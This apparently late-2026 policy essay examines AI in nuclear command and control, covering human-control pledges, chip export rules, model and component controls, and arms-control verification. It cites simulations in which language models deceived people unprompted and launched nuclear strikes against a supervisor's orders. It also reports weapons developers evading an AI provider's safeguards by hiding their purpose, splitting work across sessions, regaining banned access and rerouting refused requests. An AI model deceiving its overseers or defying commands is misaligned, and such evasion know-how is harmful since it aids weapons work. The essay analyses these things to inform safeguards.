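Most critics want to keep the promises but think they don't address the more likely dangers. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, calls a human in the loop necessary but "clearly insufficient". The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that leaders have meaningful control if they rely on assessments written by AI, or if events move so fast that they need AI to keep up. This is a strong criticism of the Biden–Xi affirmation, which doesn't cover the information used to make a decision. It applies less to the American, British and French promises, which explicitly include "informing", but their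 weakness is that nobody has specified what the human has to do.

Governments also lack an agreed definition of human control. According to *AI and nuclear command control and communications* (2024), all five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT accept the idea of keeping humans in the loop, but it is unclear how far their interpretations overlap. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) suggests that future talks should examine how much human control is necessary. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the principle into practice.

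Governments could begin such talks by deciding whether the warning officer must be able to see the original sensor data, and whether the officer can reject the software's assessment without a superior's approval. Clear answers would also weaken Russia's case against including human control in an international agreement, because Russia mainly objects that the term has no definition.

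## Controlling the supply of chips, models and components

A government that promises human control over nuclear weapons still has its military AI. Supply controls try to stop governments from acquiring that AI or the parts to build it. Similar controls on nuclear material have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine, largely because the material is well suited to them. Enriching uranium takes a specialised plant, and few civilian users need uranium near weapons grade. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile and measure its enrichment, so they can detect missing material and distinguish power-plant fuel from weapons material.

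AI is much harder to control this way. Its inputs are commercial products with vast numbers of legitimate buyers. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Developers can also distil a large model's abilities into a small one, so a limit that covers today's largest models may soon miss smaller ones that are just as capable.

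### Advanced chips

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, because few companies can make them and they can't be copied over the internet. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, but its policy has changed direction several times.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and restricted exports of some model weights (a model's trained parameters). In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. After a summit with Xi Jinping later in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip for training and running AI models. Since January 2026 US officials have reviewed applications one by one, and the chips pass through the United States so the government can collect a 25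 percent tariff. Ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, won approval, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story.

China then limited the trade itself, to reduce its dependence on American technology. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but by early November about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without explaining why.

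Two days later a new American rule took effect. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, and Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop such arrangements from getting round the limits on shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in countries under a US arms embargo. These include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), counted across linked data centres. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation.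 For the H200 that is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

and the threshold therefore corresponds to about

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is far too few to train a leading model quickly but plenty to run one. A single server with eight H200s has enough memory for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. The rule therefore restricts training large models much more than using them.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. It also formally abolished the Diffusion Rule's export category for model weights, which the government had never enforced.

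Smuggling has weakened the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). That is roughly a million chips if each uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled another diversion case, in Singapore (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). The charges are unproven and the gigawatt figure is one firm's estimate, but smuggling on anything like this scale would greatly weaken the controls.

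The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require checks on where exported chips are. The checks could be inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips. A signal's travel time limits how far away a chip can be. If a reply comes back through optical fibre within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the proposed mandates "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia told him privately that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

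The chip rules constrain China most, because its AI companies could use hundreds of thousands of these chips. The rules matter less to Russia, Iran and North Korea, whose known military AI runs mostly on much weaker hardware, and they do not limit the US armed forces. The constraint on China will last until its own manufacturers can make comparable chips in quantity, and nobody can confidently predict when that will be. Chips that have already arrived will keep working for years.

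### Do export controls buy time?

Supporters of the controls want to slow Chinese AI and preserve the American lead. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) that an advantage in computing power can limit how fast authoritarian governments' AI becomes dangerous. Even if some chips get through, the controls force buyers to pay smugglers, rent chips through intermediaries or make do with fewer.

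Opponents of export controls argue that a country that can't buy American chips will build its own, and that American companies will lose sales and influence. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Huang had a commercial interest in selling to China, but the concern about substitutes does not depend on that interest.

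The events of 2026 support part of each argument. China restricted H200 imports even though Washington had approved sales, so lifting controls would not necessarily end China's effort to replace American chips. Earlier controls may have helped convince Beijing that it needed substitutes. But the demand for smuggled chips suggests that Chinese ones are still too scarce or too weak. The November rule also had an immediate cost. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since then.

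Controls can delay military AI, but they can also push countries to develop substitutes sooner, and the dispute is over which effect is larger. For nuclear risk, it also matters which kind of AI they delay. A chip shortage would slow the training of large models for planning and decision support, but it would do much less to stop a small program from finding missile launchers in satellite images.

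### Open-weight models

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded, see what users ask the model or make them install a safer version. Users can also fine-tune the model to stop it refusing requests. The developer can still take down its own copy, change the licence for later versions or withhold the next model. A licence could forbid military use, but the developer would need a court that could enforce the ban against an army.

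Armed forces have already deployed such software, including DeepSeek in the PLA and YOLOv5 in Russia's V2U drone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese defence researcher who connected targeting software to a model on an internal network while also using Anthropic's model, Claude. The local model was probably open-weight, but this is an inference. Anthropic could ban the researcher from Claude but had no control over the local model.

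Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones on some military tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic published tests of several Claude models and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In the drone tests, each model wrote flight software for a simulated quadcopter, received the results of a launch, edited its code and tried again. In the strike test, the drone started 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle marked in its first camera image.

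| Test | Kimi K3 | Best Claude model |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a photograph (median error) | 385 km | 37 km |
| Locating a person's home from a week of posts (median error) | 26 km | 20 km |
| Hitting a parked, brightly coloured car | 15% | 80% |
| Hitting a vehicle, across all nine settings | 1.6% | 20% |
| Dropping a payload within 5 m of a still target | 83% | Nearly 100% |
| Dropping a payload within 5 m of a moving target | 53% | 77% |

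Kimi was close to the best model at locating people from text but far behind at guiding a drone into a vehicle. When the simulation jammed or falsified the GPS signal, Kimi's drone ended up more than 100 metres from its destination.

These simulations were much simpler than a battlefield, but the models also had no internet access or human help in the drone tests. Anthropic expects the gap to close eventually and warns against mistaking it for safety. The gap probably matters more to small armed groups than to Russia or China, whose engineers can already write guidance software. Open-weight releases therefore constrain none of the five states. Withholding a future model would deny them only that model, until another developer published a comparable one.

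### Hosted models

A company that runs a model on its own servers has more control, because it can see requests, refuse them and close accounts. Anthropic forbids the use of Claude for weapons development and does not offer it in China, Russia or Iran. It uses classifiers to detect forbidden requests and can require suspicious users to prove their identity.

Its September 2026 report covers six weapons cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In one, a researcher with links to the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. The software ranked targets by value and vulnerability. Midway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including an early-warning radar and a command bunker. The software counts as tested because there is no evidence that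 PLA units use it. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, but a user could just as easily enter the details of a radar that warns of nuclear attack.

In the Russian weapons-design case, freelancers built software for a swarm of small attack drones. The software could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. The freelancers tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. In a separate case, an Iran-linked user had Claude compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces from public information, along with known flaws in shipboard equipment. Anthropic does not report that anyone used this material in an attack.

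The bans came after much of the work was done. The group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude and had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently unsuccessfully. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. In a biology case, the operator of a banned service regained access within days. When Claude refused requests, that service also sent them to a competitor's model. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, calls this a reminder that one lab's safety rules "only go so far".

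Monitoring also detected users who did not know they were using Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some Kimi customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. One customer, probably affiliated with the PLA, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person.

All of this comes from Anthropic, which stands to gain from appearing vigilant and from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the report and opposed "smears", and the Russian embassy in Washington did not respond to questions, according to AsiaOne's *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* (2026). The cases are detailed enough to be credible, but they cover only users Anthropic caught. Undetected misuse matters more as models improve, and Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence,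 said models had become better at optimising drone and missile software over the past year, as reported in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

AI companies' rules mainly inconvenience users in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, who can often get around them by opening another account or switching to a local model. The rules constrain the United States much less, because Anthropic cannot see what officers ask the Pentagon's own copy of Claude.

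Developers can also copy a hosted model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 in a campaign that it attributes to Alibaba. It says Alibaba used them to train its Qwen models, many of which are open-weight. Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a model trained this way, and Anthropic cannot monitor anyone who downloads it.

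### Drone components

The components in recovered Russian drones are mostly ordinary commercial electronics, and American companies made most of the processors and memory that CSIS examined. The Nvidia Jetson computers in Russia's V2U and upgraded Shahed drones, for example, are made for robots and cameras. A Jetson Orin is too slow to count as an advanced chip under the American rules, so the November rule does not affect it. Separate sanctions on Russia apply, but the parts still reach Russia.

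Anthropic's second Russian case shows how a buyer gets around such sanctions. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau wanted German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, and claimed the customer would use them for civilian biomedical work. The manager used Claude to find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, write to suppliers without naming the real customer, and calculate how much each step would add to the price. Briefings to the manager's director openly described the plan as a way to evade European trade controls. But each request to Claude looked like routine office work, which made the scheme hard to detect.

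Component controls constrain Russia most visibly, by making parts slower and more expensive to get. Blocking a supply route works only until the buyer finds another intermediary. Iran and North Korea face similar restrictions and could use the same kinds of intermediaries. China is much less exposed because it makes many electronic components itself. The United States has no serious problem getting these parts.

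### After delivery

None of these controls can keep conventional and nuclear uses separate once a buyer has the technology. A chip licence depends on who the buyer is and how much computing power it gets, and a location check can only confirm where the chip is. The same chip could process images of both tanks and nuclear missile launchers.

Licensed chips could also contribute to nuclear operations after several legal steps. Alibaba could use licensed H200s to train a Qwen model and publish its weights. The PLA, which has already sought servers that can run Qwen, could then download the model for conventional planning and later copy it to a nuclear headquarters. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but the chip licence would not prevent it once the weights were public.

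A company that hosts a model can look for suspicious requests, but a request to find large military trucks may look the same whether the trucks carry conventional or nuclear missiles. A navigation sensor works the same way with either type of warhead. Uranium is also dual-use, but inspectors can measure its enrichment level to tell how close it is to weapons grade, and AI has no equivalent measure.

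Suppliers can still refuse to sell to an entire military, which restricts its nuclear forces along with its conventional ones. But a broad refusal also blocks uses that might make nuclear war less likely. A chip shortage could slow Chinese work on finding American missile submarines, but also work on software that helps Chinese officers recognise a false alarm.

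## Agreements and safeguards that could be checked

A government can impose export controls without its opponent's consent, but an arms control agreement binds both sides, and each wants some way to tell whether the other is cheating. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why governments have reached such agreements for some technologies and not for others. It notes that almost all technology is dual-use in the civilian–military sense to some degree, so the label alone explains little. It instead explains the difference by two properties, distinguishability and integration.

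Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian versions of a technology. It depends on what the versions look like, whether they are developed in the same way, where they are deployed, and how fast one could be converted into the other. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely at a technology that is hard to distinguish. If it is also highly integrated, close inspection reveals more, because an inspector checking one weapon also learns about others that share its parts or its base.

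| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with various kinds of verification | Nuclear material: a treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: treaties that relied on intelligence or limited inspections | Cyberweapons, space weapons since 1970, drones since 2006: no treaties |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that have many uses and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. Any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose too many secrets.

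Missiles and satellites offer evidence that changes in a technology can make arms control easier or harder. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so Washington wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites became harder to control over the same period. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and companies were finding many more uses for satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

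The sample is small, with 24 technologies and only five cases in the dead zone. One of the five is motor vehicles, which governments do not seem to have tried to limit. Another is biological weapons, which are covered by a treaty without verification. Politics also contributed to some of the failures, but politics alone does not easily explain why the United States and the Soviet Union signed a missile treaty in 1979 and made little progress on anti-satellite weapons that same year.

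### AI and the conventional–nuclear line

Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI among the 24 technologies because they excluded anything that only improves other weapons. They still extrapolate, convincingly, that military AI will fall in the dead zone, because its purpose is hidden in code and it is spreading through both armies and economies.

The two properties also help in analyzing the line between conventional and nuclear operations, where AI's uses are even harder to tell apart. The same model file could find missile launchers for conventional or nuclear strikes, and converting it from one use to the other might only require sending its output to a different headquarters.

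Governments accept inspections of nuclear power plants partly because the plants are isolated, so an inspector learns little about the country's military forces. Most American systems for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) also support conventional missions, so a Russian inspector who examined the AI in one of them would learn about conventional operations as well as nuclear ones. This integration is partly a choice, and isolating the nuclear systems would reduce the problem. It would not remove it, because a nuclear command system is itself among the most secret things a country owns.

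### A missile and a model update

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Experts on both sides could check these readings against an objective standard. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what the internal parts of neural networks do, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

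A model update is also physically tiny. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up

7,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 14 gigabytes

which fits on a cheap memory stick. Engineers could replace that file and change how a warning centre ranks threats, while the building, the staff and the computers all looked the same to a satellite.

Suppose a country hides ten banned missiles in ten of its 200 large military buildings, and inspectors visit 20 buildings at random. They have about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one missile. If the country instead hides a banned model on one of 100,000 military computers, 20 random checks have a 0.02 percent chance of reaching the right machine, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the model.

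Cryptography could partly solve the verification problem. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one of a model's parameters produces a different code. Two governments could exchange hashes of the models in their declared nuclear systems. Inspectors could later confirm that the files were unchanged without seeing their contents, which would protect some secrets. But they could not learn from a matching hash what the model does, whether the computer had reported the true hash, or whether a different model was running elsewhere. Every legitimate update would also need a new declaration. Lin's conclusion that no agreement to limit military AI could be verified is therefore slightly too strong for declared systems, but it looks right for undeclared ones.

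### What a state can do alone

Governments and analysts have several safeguards to choose from, and four of them need no agreement with an opponent.

| Measure | Needs an opponent's agreement | What an opponent can check | Effect of rapid change in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate nuclear and conventional networks | No | Some visible equipment, such as satellites | Small |
| Technical barriers to automated escalation | No | Almost nothing | Small, if the barrier is outside the model |
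| Fail-safe reviews | No | Whether a review took place | Large |
| Risk-assessment framework for NC3 | No | Only what the government publishes | Large |
| Exchange of information on AI functions | Yes | Some false statements | Moderate |
| No attacks on nuclear command | Yes | Most physical attacks, after they happen | Small |
| Limits on specified uses | Yes | Mainly limits on hardware | Depends on the wording |

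Keeping the networks apart would require separate computers, data links and, ideally, satellites for nuclear operations. A faulty AI model in a conventional system or a stray AI agent could then not reach nuclear systems directly, and an opponent in a conventional war would have less reason to attack them. Separation would be expensive, and the Pentagon plans instead to connect nuclear command with its joint network (CJADC2). Russia can track an American satellite and might come to believe that it had only a nuclear role if it never seemed to support conventional operations, but it can't see whether two computers in an American bunker are connected by a cable.

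The history of missile talks is mildly encouraging. Vaynman and Volpe argue that long-range missiles became easier to verify more because their owners began to deploy them differently than because spy satellites improved. Governments could make nuclear software easier to distinguish by running it on dedicated machines in dedicated buildings. This separation should outlast many generations of AI because it concerns equipment rather than models. People remain the weak point, since an officer could still read a conventional system's assessment aloud to a nuclear planner.

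A technical barrier is a fixed rule that the rest of the system enforces on the AI. For example, a targeting system could hold any strike on a listed nuclear site until a senior officer approved it, and a nuclear command centre could refuse any automatic request to raise its alert level. The rule has to be enforced outside the model because models do not reliably follow instructions. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which language models deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands.

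The list of nuclear sites is the weak part of this idea. It could include silos and headquarters, but not the current position of a DF-26 launcher that had recently moved. It could also be out of date, as the American map reportedly was before the strike on the school in Minab. A commander who had to wait for approval might lose a conventional target, so there would be pressure to shorten the list during a war.

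Fail-safe reviews examine the whole system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as independent, periodic reviews meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Enough reviewers could be hard to find because few people understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI.

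A year-long review could also be outdated by the time it ended, because an office that followed the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models could replace its model several times during that year. The findings would stay relevant longer if the review concentrated on things that change slowly, such as who sees the original sensor data and how crews work when the AI fails. Other governments would probably learn little from a classified review, though knowing that it took place might reassure them.

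A Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a risk-assessment framework that would test each AI system before it entered NC3. One group of tests would measure how often a model invents false information, using data similar to what it would handle in service. A second would check whether operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure still caught the system's mistakes. A third would simulate attacks, such as poisoned training data or hidden instructions in the text a model processes. The Pentagon's chief AI office and Strategic Command would run the framework, and AI specialists would join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates nuclear modernisation between the Pentagon and the Department of Energy.

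The operator tests are the most valuable part, since the experiments on automation bias so far have used aircraft silhouettes and cadets. But the memo does not say what result would be good enough. Even a modest standard takes a lot of testing. To be 95 percent confident that a system makes a serious error in fewer than one of every 1,000 uses, testers need n independent trials without an error, where

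(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3,000

At 20 realistic trials a day, that would take 150 days, and testing would have to start again with each new model. Such a framework is practical only if nuclear organisations keep the same model in service for years, which conflicts with the Pentagon's wish to use the newest one.

### What needs an opponent

Fujimoto and Benz explain that confidence-building measures reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Governments could tell each other which nuclear functions use AI. For example, China might declare that an officer always sees the original radar data before anyone passes on a missile warning. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states start by identifying which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising.

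Such a statement could be false, and an opponent could rarely prove that it was. It would still have some value, because China and the United States reportedly each assume that the other is pursuing nuclear AI, and a government that lied would risk exposure by a spy or a defector. The statement would reveal less than source code, but it might still reveal too much. An enemy who knew that software combined data from several radars would know what to deceive. Declarations about functions would remain accurate after most model updates, as long as both sides reported any change in function.

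Governments could also promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems. This fits Vaynman and Volpe's advice to manage behaviour rather than limit capabilities for technologies in the dead zone. A country can usually tell without inspectors that a missile has hit its radar. But, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, a state can respond only after the damage is done. With nuclear command, that may be too late. Cyber operations are harder to judge, because a hacker who enters a network to spy can look just like one preparing to disable it.

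A promise not to attack nuclear command systems is harder to keep when those systems also serve conventional forces. The United States would have to spare a Chinese command post even if it was also directing attacks on American ships, and China could move more conventional operations there to protect them. Both governments could keep the promise more easily if they first separated their nuclear and conventional networks.

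Some limits on specific uses would be much easier to verify than others. A ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles would cover physical objects that inspectors could count, though Russia would have to give up Poseidon. A ban on AI that tracks mobile launchers would be neither verifiable nor acceptable to governments, because the software is hard to find and armies want it for conventional war. A ban on machines that order a nuclear launch would require most governments to give up little, but it would be almost impossible to verify. They might sign one anyway, as they did with the ban on biological weapons.

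The wording of an agreement also affects how easily it can be checked and how long it stays useful. The 1925 Geneva Protocol restricted only the battlefield use of chemical and biological weapons, which is easier to observe than their production or storage. A limit on what an AI system may do would last longer than a limit on its size, because developers keep fitting the same abilities into smaller models.

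### Diplomacy in late 2026

The main international meetings on military AI are the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States endorsed the 2024 summit's non-binding blueprint, but China did not. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither signed the declaration. Su and colleagues recommend these summits as a place to agree on principles, but the countries with the most military AI would have to join in.

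The United States, Russia and China are also among the five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. As of July, there were no known talks between the major nuclear-armed states on human control.

Washington and Beijing have made more progress. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments held a dialogue on AI in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that, after Xi's visit to Washington that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November. Public reporting does not show whether that exchange took place. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

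That memorandum may be the more useful of the two for reducing nuclear risk. Neither government has publicly defined an "AI incident", and a targeting system that correctly finds a launcher but leads officers to misread the launcher's movements might not count as one. A call between military headquarters could help in such a case even if no one knew AI was involved. It would require no inspection, but each side would have to believe what the other said.

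Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By this account, the understanding goes further than the one between Biden and Xi in 2024, because it covers conventional operations too. But the account comes from one American official, who did not cite an agreed text or say what counts as "major". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

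On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that putting AI into nuclear command was "a recipe for catastrophe" and asked for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Any UN member could take part, including Iran and North Korea, but the proposal binds none of them. Independent oversight of military models would also risk exposing secrets.

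The United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea did not sign the Paris Call of 9 November. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments as signatories, including those of France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They promised to work on common evaluations and to share information about serious incidents. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration does not mention military use. The developers also promised to be able to shut down their models, but only for operations "within their control", which would not include a copy of Claude that the Pentagon runs on its own network.

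Iran and North Korea are also outside the US–China talks and the five-power group. Washington and Seoul must therefore rely mainly on safeguards that do not need North Korea's agreement, and some of these would have military drawbacks. For example, a rule that delayed strikes on possible nuclear launchers would also protect North Korea's 600 mm launchers while they fired conventional missiles at South Korean bases.
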